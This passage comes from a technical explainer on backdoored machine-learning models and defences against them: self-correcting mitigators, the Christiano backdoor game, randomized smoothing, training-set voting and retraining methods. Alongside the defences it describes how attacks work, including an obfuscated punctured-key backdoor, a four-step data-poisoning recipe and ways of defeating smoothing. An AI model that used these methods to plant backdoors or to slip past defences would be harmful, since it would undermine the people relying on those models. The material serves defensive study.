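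The bit-flipping test also shows how much the defender gains from the model's accuracy. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) proves that queries that change only a constant number of bits in a random example don't help agnostic learning under the uniform distribution. The test uses such queries and still works, because the defender can reject a model that is wrong on almost half of all inputs, while an agnostic learner has to succeed even when the best parity is wrong that often.

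### Functions with no pattern

Suppose a separate coin flip determined whether each of the 2ⁿ possible filings was fraudulent. Goldwasser and colleagues show that queries would then barely help. A global mitigator with k labelled examples and q queries can do no better than record all the answers in a table and guess the rest. A learner can fill an equally large table with about 2(k + q) random examples, where the factor of two allows for repeats.

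The lemma covers mitigators for which k and q are each at most a quarter of 2ⁿ. The table then contains at most half of all filings, and guesses on the rest are wrong half the time, so the expected error is at least 25%. These mitigators therefore use no fewer resources than learning and are also not very accurate.

A local mitigator fails too, even though it can query the model on the filing in question. Eve can reverse her model's answer on that one filing with almost no loss of accuracy. A secure mitigator must give nearly the same answer whether or not she has done this, so it has to ignore the model's answer on that filing. The other filings contain no information about this one, so the mitigator can do no better than guess at random.

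Any two linear functions disagree on half of all inputs, so a model that is wrong on 5% of inputs can be close to only one of them, whatever Eve did. Two patternless functions, however, may disagree on a single input, in which case a nearly perfect model fits both. It therefore helps a defender if the possible ground truths disagree on many inputs, just as valid messages in an error-correcting code differ in many positions. The defender must also be able to find the nearby function faster with queries than with random examples.

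### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the same problem as a game:

1. The attacker picks an input distribution and a true function f from an agreed class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from the distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
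4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must tell which.

All answers are yes or no, so a defender who recognises a trigger also knows the true answer, which is the opposite of the model's. The game differs from the setting of Goldwasser and colleagues in most other respects:

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
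|---|---|---|
| Who picks the distribution and true function | Nature | The attacker |
| Who picks the trigger | The attacker | Chance |
| Noise in the true labels | Allowed | None |
| Clean labelled examples | Available | Unavailable; examples carry the suspect model's labels |
| Access to the suspect model | Black-box | White-box |
| Permitted suspect models | Any accurate function | Accurate functions in the agreed class |
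| What the defender must recover | A canonical answer, which may be wrong | The true answer |

Eve's whitelist fits this game if her customers are a random selection of taxpayers who approach her before she delivers the model. Her tax evasion service doesn't fit, because she designs its triggers herself.

The trigger must be random and independent of the true function, as Christiano and colleagues show with functions that return "yes" on exactly one input. Suppose the attacker sees the trigger x* before picking the true function f. The attacker can then choose an f that returns "yes" only at x*, and an f* that returns "yes" only at another random input x′. These functions disagree on just two inputs, and the attacker has in effect removed a backdoor from f instead of adding one to f*. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, which is also random and independent of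 x′. Either way, the defender sees a function with one random "yes" and an unrelated random input, so no test can do better than guessing.

This happens even though the class has VC dimension 1, which makes it about as simple as a class can be. Requiring x* to be drawn at random after the attacker has fixed f breaks the symmetry, because x* is then very unlikely to be the one input on which f outputs "yes".

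Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker pick the trigger and still avoid this problem, because they don't require the mitigator to give the true answer. Suppose exactly one possible filing is fraudulent. A mitigator that always answers "not fraud" is secure, because it doesn't use Eve's model and so she can't influence it. It is wrong on only one filing in 2ⁿ, but that filing is the only fraudulent one.

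### Who wins the game

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the class's VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best possible chance of winning is max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)), where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender uses the suspect model to label small batches of examples, then predicts the true answer at the given input from those batches, using a voting method adapted from Hanneke and colleagues. Each batch is small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs.

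The proof bounds the defender's probability of losing at about 15dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class and ε is the fraction of inputs the attacker may alter. For a class with VC dimension 100, the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games if the attacker may alter one input in 100,000, but the bound guarantees nothing if the attacker may alter one in 1,000. No defender can tolerate a much larger fraction of altered inputs than the bound allows. The class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way, so the attacker can change the answer on one of them and still have a function in the class, which doesn't look unusual.

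This defence may take exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, the defender can use it to make the predictions instead, which makes the defence efficient. But some efficiently defendable classes can't be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues describe one made of 2ⁿ random functions. Nearly every pair of them disagrees on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose and the defender wins automatically. They call the example contrived and know of no natural class with this property.

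Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers anything a computer can calculate quickly. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, and publishes it in obfuscated form. To plant the backdoor, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one that works on every input except x*, hard-codes the wrong answer for x*, and obfuscates the result.

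If the attacker had hardcoded the correct answer at x*, the program would compute the same function as the original, and obfuscation would hide the change. Without the full key, the correct answer at x* looks random, so no efficient test can distinguish it from the wrong one. A polynomial-time defender therefore does barely better than guessing, even with the complete code. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because the two functions disagree on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs.

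This construction resembles the patternless ground truth, except that it has a pattern nobody can see. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like it, but they consider less formal obfuscation in trained networks much more plausible.

Decision trees are easy to defend when inputs are uniformly distributed. The defender follows the given input down the tree and raises an alarm if the leaf it reaches is unusually deep. The defender needs no examples, and the check takes about as long as evaluating the tree once.

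Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change its output on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the true tree and depth b in the backdoored one, the two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on the bits checked along the two paths. There are at most a + b such bits, so the trees disagree on at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. This means a + b must be at least 40, and one of the leaves must be at depth 20 or more. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the true tree with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. Flagging any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more is therefore right at least 99.9% of the time.

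### Reading the model

Goldwasser and colleagues treat the suspect model as a black box and leave open whether using its weights or code could make mitigation more efficient. The depth check shows that weights or code can help with detection in at least one class of functions. Christiano and colleagues call defences that use this information mechanistic, because they examine how the model arrives at its answer. They ask whether an efficient defence exists for circuits of logarithmic depth, which are more powerful than small decision trees but might be too weak to support obfuscation.

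Looking for parts of the circuit that receive inputs they almost never receive otherwise will not catch every backdoor. Thomas Read found a formula that agrees with the rule "the last two bits are both 1" except when the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives every combination of values at least one time in eight, so no gate receives an unusual combination at the trigger.

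Rewriting the formula in a logically equivalent form exposes the backdoor as a component that is true only when the first n − 1 bits are all 1. A defender might therefore succeed by simplifying a circuit before examining it, but nobody has shown how to do this reliably for formulas in general.

### Candidates from complexity theory

Complexity theorists look for more functions with random self-reducibility for reasons unrelated to backdoors. A worst-case to average-case reduction turns a program that is right on most inputs into one that is right on every input. A local mitigator does the same when its canonical answer is the true one. Whether such a reduction helps against Eve depends on which inputs it allows the original program to get wrong.

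Nareddy and Mishra (*Recovery Reductions in the Random Noise Model via Group Theory*, 2025) correct errors for many well-known hard problems, including whether a logical formula has a solution and whether a network contains a large clique, a group in which everyone is connected to everyone else. Their method tolerates errors on almost half of all inputs, but the errors must fall on a random set of inputs. It relies on symmetry. Renaming the members of a network doesn't change whether it contains a clique, so the method can use the answers for renamed copies to correct a wrong answer.

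Eve could corrupt every renamed copy of the network she cares about. A network of 20 members has at most 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) renamed copies, out of 2¹⁹⁰ possible networks, so she would corrupt fewer than one in 10³⁸.

A better method for these problems probably doesn't exist, at least with queries fixed in advance. Nareddy and Mishra cite earlier proofs that if such a method could correct errors placed anywhere, even at low error rates, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Most complexity theorists consider that very unlikely. The proofs don't rule out methods that choose each query based on earlier answers.

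A more promising function is whether a network has an odd or even number of cliques of size k. Nareddy and Mishra cite a 2020 reduction by Oded Goldreich that works wherever the errors are, as long as they affect at most a fraction 2^(−k²) of networks. That limit is one in 512 for cliques of three and about one in 34 million for cliques of five.

Other methods work with much less accurate programs. *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems* (Asadi, Hirahara and Shimizu, 2026) considers programs that multiply a vector by a fixed matrix over a finite field. The usual self-corrector needs the program to be right on more than three quarters of inputs. The paper's quantum algorithm works if the program is right on any fixed share of inputs, even 1%, and can be much faster than direct multiplication.

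However, the algorithm must be able to look up entries of the matrix. Asadi and colleagues show why with a program that always returns zero. If only the matrix's first row contains non-zero entries, this program is right on half of all inputs over the field {0, 1}, whatever those entries are, so querying the program reveals nothing about them. In machine learning, the matrix would be the unknown ground truth, and a defender who could look it up would not need Eve's model.

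A defender could also run Bitween, the program that Erata and colleagues built to discover self-reductions, on the suspect model. If it found an equation that Eve's accurate model satisfied at random points, the ground truth would satisfy the same equation at most points. But their definition of an approximate reduction allows the equation to fail on a small fraction of inputs, and the filing Eve cares about might be one of them. Mathematicians have proved that a function that satisfies the equation for linearity almost everywhere is close to a function that satisfies it everywhere. The defender would need a similar theorem for each new equation.

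### Natural language

In their April 2026 lecture notes, Vafa and colleagues list open questions that include what mathematical structure mitigation requires and whether natural language is randomly self-reducible "in any meaningful way". An answer to the second question would matter a lot in practice because many of the models people download process text.

For language, the definition would require a way to turn any message into several queries, each of which looks like an ordinary random message on its own, and a rule for computing the answer to the original message from the answers to the queries. The queries would only have to match ordinary messages approximately. Suppose any particular text is at most C times as likely to appear as a query as it is to appear as an ordinary message. If the model is wrong on a fraction ε of ordinary messages, it is wrong on a given query with probability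 at most Cε. With k queries per vote, a majority vote works as long as kCε is below one half.

Paraphrasing is the most obvious way to produce related messages, and the recovery rule is easy because all paraphrases should get the same answer, but it makes C enormous. If paraphrases of a message make up one in a billion ordinary messages, C is at least a billion, and Eve can corrupt every paraphrase while lowering the model's accuracy by only a billionth. Renamed networks fail for the same reason.

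Splitting a question into simpler ones might give a smaller C, because many questions share the same parts. The office could ask separately about a filing's income, deductions and foreign accounts. But some part has to contain whatever makes the filing unusual, and Eve can attach her trigger to that part. Random shifts avoid this for linear functions, because neither query alone reveals anything about the input. For language, a defender would need questions that each reveal almost nothing about the original message but whose answers together determine the answer to it.

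## Smoothing over nearby inputs and voting over training subsets

Nobody has found such questions for language, and most other practical tasks also lack a known algebraic structure. A defender might still know that a tiny change to an input rarely changes its correct label, and can then take a vote among the model's predictions on slightly altered copies of the input. A defender who trains their own model also has the training data, and can take a vote among models trained on different parts of it.

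### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a model's answer with its most common answer on many randomly perturbed copies of the input. To make each copy, the defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number in the input. Researchers developed the method to defend against adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that make even a model without a backdoor fail.

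Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how stable this answer is. Suppose a fraud model answers "fraud" on a share p of the noisy copies of a filing x, where p is more than one half. Then the smoothed model answers "fraud" for every filing whose straight-line distance from x is less than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so the answer does not change within a distance of about 1.16.

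To see why, suppose someone moves the filing by a distance r. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap, so a model that answers "fraud" on 99% of the old cloud must also do so on much of the new one. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst model has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement, with all its "pass" answers on the side the cloud moves towards. For this model, the share of "fraud" answers falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, the share falls to 63% after a movement of 1, still a majority, and to 50% after a movement of 1.16. Because the actual model could be this worst one, nobody can guarantee a larger radius from p alone.

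The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it applies to one that Eve built. If the tax office receives a doctored filing and the radius around it is larger than the change Eve made, the smoothed model would have given the original filing the same answer, so the customer gained nothing from the doctoring.

The office has to estimate p by sampling. To be 99.9% sure that p is at least 0.99, it needs about 690 noisy copies that all get the same answer. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies for each certificate, which took 110 seconds per photograph on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ. Smoothing without a certificate is much faster. A prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, though the procedure gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close.

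### Choosing the amount of noise

For a given p, doubling σ doubles the radius. But more noise hides details the model uses, so p falls. Vafa and colleagues note that the model is unchanged when σ = 0, and that as σ grows without limit, the smoothed model gives the same answer to every input.

The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show how much accuracy falls as the radius grows. The last column counts only photographs that the smoothed model classified correctly and certified at the given radius.

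| σ | Accuracy without a guarantee | Accuracy with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1; 19% at radius 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

These radii are small. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a radius of 1 can change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by about 3% of the brightness range each.

Cohen and colleagues trained these models on noisy photographs. A model trained only on clean photographs may classify noisy ones badly, because in high dimensions the two hardly overlap. The tax office could ask Eve to train her model with noise, and use its own labelled filings to check the smoothed model's accuracy.

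### Averaging a score

The certificate for a classifier depends on how consistently the model answers near one input, and Eve controls that. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues avoided this dependence by considering models that output a score between −1 and 1. Their evaluation-time defence replaces the model's score h(x) by the average of h(x + t), where t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They prove two things about the averaged score:

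- Between any two inputs, it changes by at most 3.84/σ times the distance between them. This holds for every model, however Eve built it.
- Its average error exceeds that of the original model by at most 2Lσ√n, where n is the number of figures in the input. This requires uniformly distributed inputs and a true score that changes by at most L per unit of distance.

The number of queries doesn't depend on n. About 2,900 are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and about 290,000 to estimate it to within 0.01.

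Suppose Eve's trigger moves a filing by a distance r, and the office wants this to change the score by no more than ¼. Then σ must be about 15r, which makes the bound on the added error about 31√n·Lr. The true score can change by at most Lr over the same distance, so the added error for a filing with 100 figures could be about 300 times that maximum. A sharper bound on the slope, following from a result that Cohen and colleagues cite, reduces the factor to about 64. The defence therefore suits tasks in which a change the size of the trigger makes almost no difference to the true score.

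The accuracy bound also assumes that the true score changes slowly across the edge of the set of possible filings. The proof treats all scores outside this set as zero. If every possible filing had a true score of 1, even a perfect model would lose accuracy, because the average would include zeros from outside. If the set is a 100-dimensional unit ball, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 1 and moves nearly every copy outside. The office could instead use the model's own scores outside the set, but Eve can set those scores freely.

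Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the office can try the defence without knowing whether the assumptions hold. The limit on how fast the averaged score changes is guaranteed, and the office can measure the accuracy on fresh labelled examples.

### Corrupting a whole neighbourhood

An attacker who expects smoothing can use a larger trigger. In the signature backdoor, noise would spoil an unprotected signature, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that Eve could store the signature with an error-correcting code, which would let the model recover it from a noisy copy.

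As Goldwasser and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper, Eve can also defeat smoothing without a trigger by corrupting every input near the one she cares about. Suppose filings are uniformly distributed over a 100-dimensional unit ball and the office uses σ = 0.05, so the noise has a typical length of 0.5. Eve makes her model pass every filing within distance 0.6 of her customer's. More than 99% of the noisy copies fall in this region, so the smoothed model passes the customer's filing. The office would even obtain a certificate that the answer is stable within a distance of about 0.14.

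Eve loses almost no accuracy, because the corrupted region contains fewer than one filing in 10²². This also doesn't conflict with the 2022 theorem. The averaged score still changes slowly around the customer's filing, and its average error is low, but the score is wrong for that customer. So smoothing can block the tax evasion service when the changes are small, but it doesn't block a whitelist.

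More queries wouldn't solve this problem if the office knows only that the true score changes slowly. Suppose the true score is either zero everywhere, or zero except for a smooth bump that rises to 1 at one filing and falls to zero at a distance of ½ from it. The bump covers at most one part in 10³⁰ of the ball, so random audits will almost certainly miss it. Any score for the central filing is then off by at least ½ in one of the two cases, as with the two polynomials that a model returning only zeros fits equally well.

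The mitigators for linear functions and polynomials avoid neighbourhood corruption because correlated sampling spreads their queries over the whole domain. This approach requires assuming that distant filings determine the answer, whereas smoothing assumes only that nearby filings have similar answers. Vafa and colleagues describe combining the two approaches as an open question.

### Large triggers through poisoned data

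An attacker can plant a large trigger without directly modifying the model. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (*Universal Backdoor Attacks*, 2023) poisoned the training data of an image classifier so that one family of triggers could make it assign any photograph to any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

1. They ran sample photographs through a publicly available classifier and reduced its internal description of each one to 30 numbers.
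2. They gave each class a 30-bit code. Each bit records whether the class's average is above or below the overall average on one of the 30 numbers, so similar classes get similar codes.
3. They drew the code as 30 black or white squares in the corner of a photograph, and labelled the photograph with the class that the code stands for.
4. They put 2,000 such photographs into the training set, which is two per class and 0.16% of the whole.

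A network trained on this data followed the trigger 80.1% of the time, averaged over all classes, and this rose to 95.5% with 5,000 poisoned photographs. When each class had an unrelated random patch instead, the rate was only 0.1% with 2,000 photographs and 2.1% with 5,000. The shared codes help because a network that learns one class's trigger also learns about the others. When Schneider and colleagues poisoned just one photograph in each of 100 classes and many more in the remaining 900, the success rate on the 100 classes rose above 70%. The backdoored networks were as accurate on clean photographs as a network without a backdoor.

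Goldwasser and colleagues cite this attack as evidence that poisoned data can defeat smoothing even if training is honest. The published experiments on defences don't show this directly, because they tested only four methods that change the network, and smoothing wasn't one of them. Schneider and colleagues only argue that defences against adversarial examples don't work on triggers of this kind.

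The size of the triggers supports their argument. The patch covers 3.8% of the photograph, or 5,760 colour values in a 224 by 224 image. If it changes each value by half the brightness range, it moves the photograph a distance of about 38. Their second type of trigger, a faint pattern blended over the whole photograph, moves it about as far. Both distances are well above 3, the largest radius in the ImageNet results above.

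Noise with σ = 0.5 also leaves the patch easy to distinguish. Averaging the 192 colour values in each square reduces the noise to about 0.04, while black and white differ by 1. A network trained on noisy copies of the poisoned photographs could probably learn the trigger. A network trained without noise might miss the patch in noisy copies, but it might also misclassify noisy copies of clean photographs.

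### Hiding, purifying and rewriting the input

A defender could remove some parts of the input completely instead of changing every part a little with Gaussian noise. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) describe their earlier work on randomized ablation, which keeps a few randomly chosen pixels, blanks out the rest, and takes a vote over many such copies. For the median ImageNet test photograph, it guaranteed that changing any 16 pixels would not change the answer, compared with one pixel for the previous method.

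Schneider and colleagues' patch covers 1,920 pixels. For most copies to miss it completely, the defender could keep at most 17 of the photograph's 50,176 pixels in each copy, far too few to recognise anything. Keeping one solid block of pixels would work better, because most blocks miss a patch in the corner, but every block would still contain part of a pattern blended over the whole photograph.

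Input purification is meant to keep more of the picture. The defender damages the photograph with noise or masks, then reconstructs it with a generative model trained on clean photographs. A checkerboard in the corner is unusual in natural photographs, so the reconstruction will probably leave it out. However, an attacker who knows about the defence can choose a trigger that belongs in natural photographs, such as a pair of sunglasses, and a good reconstruction would preserve it. Heavier damage removes more triggers, but the generative model then has to fill in more of the content, which reduces accuracy on clean photographs. If the defender downloads the generative model from a stranger, it may also contain a backdoor.

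For language models, the defender can make many copies of a prompt, delete or replace random words in each, and take a majority vote over the answers. If each word is deleted with probability q, a trigger that needs ten particular words survives in fewer than half of the copies once q exceeds about 7%. A trigger of one rare word survives in a fraction 1 − q of the copies, so the defender would have to delete more than half of the words to outvote it. If the attacker uses the word twice and either occurrence is enough, q must exceed about 71%. Short, repeated triggers are therefore the hardest to remove this way, and they are also easy to use.

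The defender can ask a trusted model to paraphrase the prompt and give only the paraphrase to the suspect model. Paraphrasing can remove a rare word without losing the prompt's meaning, so it should work against odd strings and unusual spellings, including a doctored address on a tax filing. It can't work when the trigger is part of the meaning, such as a topic, a date or a person's name, because an accurate paraphrase has to keep it. Voting is also difficult when models write free text, because two good answers rarely match word for word and the defender needs a way to decide which ones agree.

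Anyone testing these defences should therefore let the attacker choose the trigger after learning how the defence works. A low attack success rate against a fixed patch or a fixed rare word may only mean that the attacker wasn't trying to get past the defence. They should also report accuracy on clean inputs, because a purifier that blanked out every photograph would stop every trigger but also make the photographs impossible to classify.

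### Voting over parts of the training data

Suppose the tax office trains its own fraud model on past filings and Eve has slipped some doctored examples into the collection. The office doesn't know which examples are hers, but it can limit how many of its models each one affects. The method of Levine and Feizi works as follows:

1. Assign each training example to one of k groups by a fixed rule that depends only on that example.
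2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Run all k models on the new input and return the most common answer, with a fixed rule for ties.

Adding or deleting one example changes only one group, and so at most one vote. The fixed rule in step 1 prevents an inserted example from moving others between groups. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged group always produces the same model.

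Suppose the office trains 50 models, and for one filing 34 vote "fraud" and 16 vote "pass", with ties going to "pass". Each inserted or deleted training example can switch at most one vote from "fraud" to "pass". Eight switches would leave the vote at 26 to 24, still "fraud", but a ninth would make it a tie and change the answer to "pass". The certificate for this filing therefore covers up to eight insertions or deletions. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the altered version may belong to a different group, so the certificate covers up to four altered examples.

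The certificate holds even though the office sees the data only after Eve has tampered with it. If eight changes to the data can't alter the answer, undoing eight changes that Eve made can't alter it either. The office therefore gets the same answer it would have got from clean data, which makes the ensemble trained on clean data a kind of canonical model.

This guarantee holds for triggers of any size. It applies to the filing as received, whether or not it has been altered, and depends only on the number of poisoned training examples. Models trained on clean data have never learned Eve's trigger, so she has little reason to expect it to affect their answer.

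The difficulty is that each model sees only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, and on MNIST, a much easier set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of all test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned examples tolerated |
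|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

A certificate can never exceed half the number of models, so tolerating more poison requires more models. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 makes each one less accurate, which shrinks the margins and lowers the median certificate. Nine examples are less than 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

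The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the images and needs labels only from its own group. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 wrong labels.

### Random subsets

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, use bagging, a standard way of combining models trained on random subsets that may overlap. Each model learns from k examples drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from a training set of N. If an attacker has altered r of the N examples, a subset contains none of them with probability (1 − r/N)ᵏ.

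For example, with N = 60,000 and k = 100, 90% of the models might give one answer and 10% another. If the attacker alters 305 examples, about 40% of the subsets contain at least one of them. In the worst case, the models trained on these subsets all switch from the leading answer to the other one. The leading share then falls from 90% to just over 50%, so the overall answer stays the same, but one more altered example could change it. Jia and colleagues prove that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about how the models learn.

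In an MNIST experiment with 1,000 models, each trained on 100 examples, the vote was correct and certified on 91.1% of test images with 100 poisoned examples. These certificates hold only with high probability because they rely on vote shares estimated from a limited number of models, whereas the certificates from disjoint groups are exact.

Both methods treat each input as if the attacker had used the whole poisoning budget on it. But Eve has to poison one training set for all her customers, and the poisoned examples that help one may not help another. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) solves an integer optimisation problem to find the largest number of predictions that an attacker can change at once. It also replaces the random choice of subsets with a fixed rule that limits how many subsets any one example can enter.

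### How much poison any learner can tolerate

Better voting schemes can't reduce the guaranteed error below a certain limit. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who sees the test input and then replaces a share η of the training examples to cause an error on it. If some function in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is proportional to dη, where d is the class's VC dimension. For a VC dimension of 100 and one poisoned example in 10,000, this is about 1%, up to a constant factor.

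The lower bound holds even if the learner has unlimited computing time and uses random numbers that the attacker can't see. A learner that reaches the optimal rate can also certify its predictions on all but a small share of inputs against nearly as many poisoned examples as the attacker's budget allows.

If no function in the class fits the data perfectly, the achievable error is a constant multiple of the best function's error, plus a term proportional to dη. Learners that don't use randomness can't avoid some multiple. Hanneke and colleagues construct a task with only two candidate functions on which the attacker can force any such learner to at least twice the best function's error. If the best possible fraud model is wrong on 10% of filings, such an attack could raise the error to 20%.

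Schneider and colleagues' attack is well beyond what voting certificates can cover. Their 2,000 poisoned photographs replace existing ones, and each replacement counts as a deletion and an insertion, for a total of 4,000 changes. To tolerate these, a defender would need more than 8,000 models trained on disjoint groups of photographs. Each model would learn from only about 160 photographs, though the task has 1,000 classes.

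### When the defender has only the finished model

None of these certificates helps the tax office if Eve delivers a finished model. The office has no training data to divide, and copies of the finished model would all contain the same backdoor, so a vote among them wouldn't remove it. Eve may also have written the backdoor directly into the weights, in which case there are no poisoned examples and a limit on their number doesn't constrain her. Even if she handed over a training set, the office would have to train a model itself to tell whether she had used it.

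The office could use Eve's model only to label separate batches of filings, then train a new model on each batch and let the new models vote, as in the inefficient defence of Christiano and colleagues. If Eve has corrupted one filing in a million, a batch of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of containing a corrupted filing, so almost all the new models would be free of her influence. This saves audits, but the office has to do all the training again.

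It also needs a much more accurate model than the one in the tax example. Eve's model is wrong on 10% of filings. If she chose which ones, every batch of 10,000 would contain about 1,000 wrong labels, enough to teach all the new models the same backdoor.

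## Retraining a network to remove unknown backdoors

If the tax office can't afford to train a new model, it could train Eve's model a little further. Many methods change a suspect network's weights to try to destroy a backdoor without finding its trigger. They need white-box access and usually a small set of clean labelled examples. Unlike self-correction and voting, they aren't proven to remove Eve's influence, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

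Clean examples contain no triggers, so a network's error on them is the same whether or not its backdoor works. If training only reduces this error, any removal of the backdoor is a side effect. Each method therefore depends on a guess about where in the network a backdoor is and which changes would disrupt it.

### Fine-tuning, pruning, distillation and forgetting

Fine-tuning means continuing to train the suspect network on clean examples. It can remove a backdoor if learning the ordinary task a little better disturbs the weights that the backdoor uses. But the usual loss for classifiers changes the weights in proportion to how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answer. If the network already gives the correct class a probability of 99.9%, the correction is about a thousandth of its maximum size. In *Selective Amnesia*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) therefore expect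 fine-tuning to have little effect on a well-trained network with a backdoor.

Some variants of fine-tuning force larger changes to the weights. One gives the final layer new random weights before fine-tuning and penalises any return to the old ones. It assumes that this layer holds the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen class. Another, FT-SAM, looks for weights that keep the error on clean data low even when they are perturbed, on the theory that ordinary fine-tuning gets stuck near the original weights.

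Pruning deletes parts of the network. Image classifiers often consist of layers of filters that each respond to some visual pattern. In 2018, researchers noticed that a few filters in the last of these layers responded only to images containing the backdoor trigger. Their method, fine-pruning, runs clean images through the network and deletes filters, starting with those that respond most weakly on average, until accuracy on held-out images falls below a set level. It then fine-tunes the remaining network.

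This assumes that a backdoor has its own filters, which lie idle on clean images. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) points out that the evidence for such a division is weak. When the inventors of a later pruning method measured how strongly each filter reacted to a trigger, most filters reacted at least a little, and they didn't fall into two separate groups.

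Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The defender has no clean teacher, so one method fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network to serve as the teacher, then trains the original to focus on the same parts of each image. If fine-tuning left the backdoor in the teacher, the student may keep it.

A different method uses the suspect network as the teacher. To create the student, the defender copies the network and replaces some of the copy's weights with random numbers, especially in the later layers. The student then learns to match the teacher's output probabilities on images that need no labels and can even come from another source. The method assumes that ordinary images don't activate the backdoor, so that the student relearns only the ordinary task.

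Zhu, Tang and colleagues make the network forget on purpose. Their method, SEAM, has two steps:

1. Give each clean example a random wrong label and train the network on these labels until its accuracy collapses. For a task with ten classes, training stops once accuracy falls below 20%.
2. Train the network on clean examples with correct labels until its accuracy recovers.

Training on wrong labels produces a large error, so the weights move much further than in fine-tuning. Most of the change happens near the output. The earlier layers keep much of their ability to extract useful features, so the network relearns its ordinary task quickly from clean data. The backdoor should not return, because that data contains no examples of it.

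SEAM scored around 90% on a measure that rewards high clean accuracy and low attack success. It took under a minute and used clean data amounting to 0.1% of the training set. Rival methods took about an hour and scored between 50% and just over 70%. SEAM requires clean examples from the same distribution as the real inputs. Its success also depends on the backdoor using the weights that the wrong labels disturb.

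### A comparison of sixteen methods

Dunnett and colleagues compared sixteen methods in 122,236 experiments. They used eight attacks, three image datasets, four network designs and three proportions of poisoned training data, which gives 288 attack scenarios. They gave the defender the network's weights and 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, but no triggered images.

Besides the attack success rate, the comparison measures how much the treatment lowers clean accuracy and how far accuracy on triggered images falls below the network's original clean accuracy.

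A retrained network can have a low attack success rate and still misclassify many triggered images. Suppose retraining reduces a network's accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 90% to 86%. The network now assigns just 5% of triggered images to the attacker's class, but it classifies only 45% of them correctly. If a sticker on a stop sign used to make a car read "speed limit" and now makes it read "give way", the attacker no longer controls the answer but can still cause an accident.

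Most newer methods didn't improve on the two from 2018, fine-pruning and plain fine-tuning. No other pruning method had a better median result than fine-pruning. Among the fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU were clearly better than plain fine-tuning at removing backdoors, and both reduced accuracy on clean images more. SAU searches for small image changes that make the original and treated networks give the same wrong answer, then trains the treated network to resist them. Even these two methods often failed to restore correct answers on triggered images.

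A method that worked well against one attack could fail against another, and fine-tuning methods reduced clean accuracy more when given fewer images. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences with more than 3,000 experiments of its own, also found that a defence's effectiveness depends heavily on how researchers set up the test.

This variation is especially dangerous because a real defender can't see it. Dunnett and colleagues note that a defender without triggered images can measure only clean accuracy after treatment. Most methods have settings, such as how much to prune, and this defender can adjust them only to preserve clean accuracy. That favours the gentlest treatment, which may leave the backdoor in place.

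The comparison may also overstate how well the methods work, because it used standard attacks, none designed to survive a particular method. It did not include SEAM.

### Backdoors that come back

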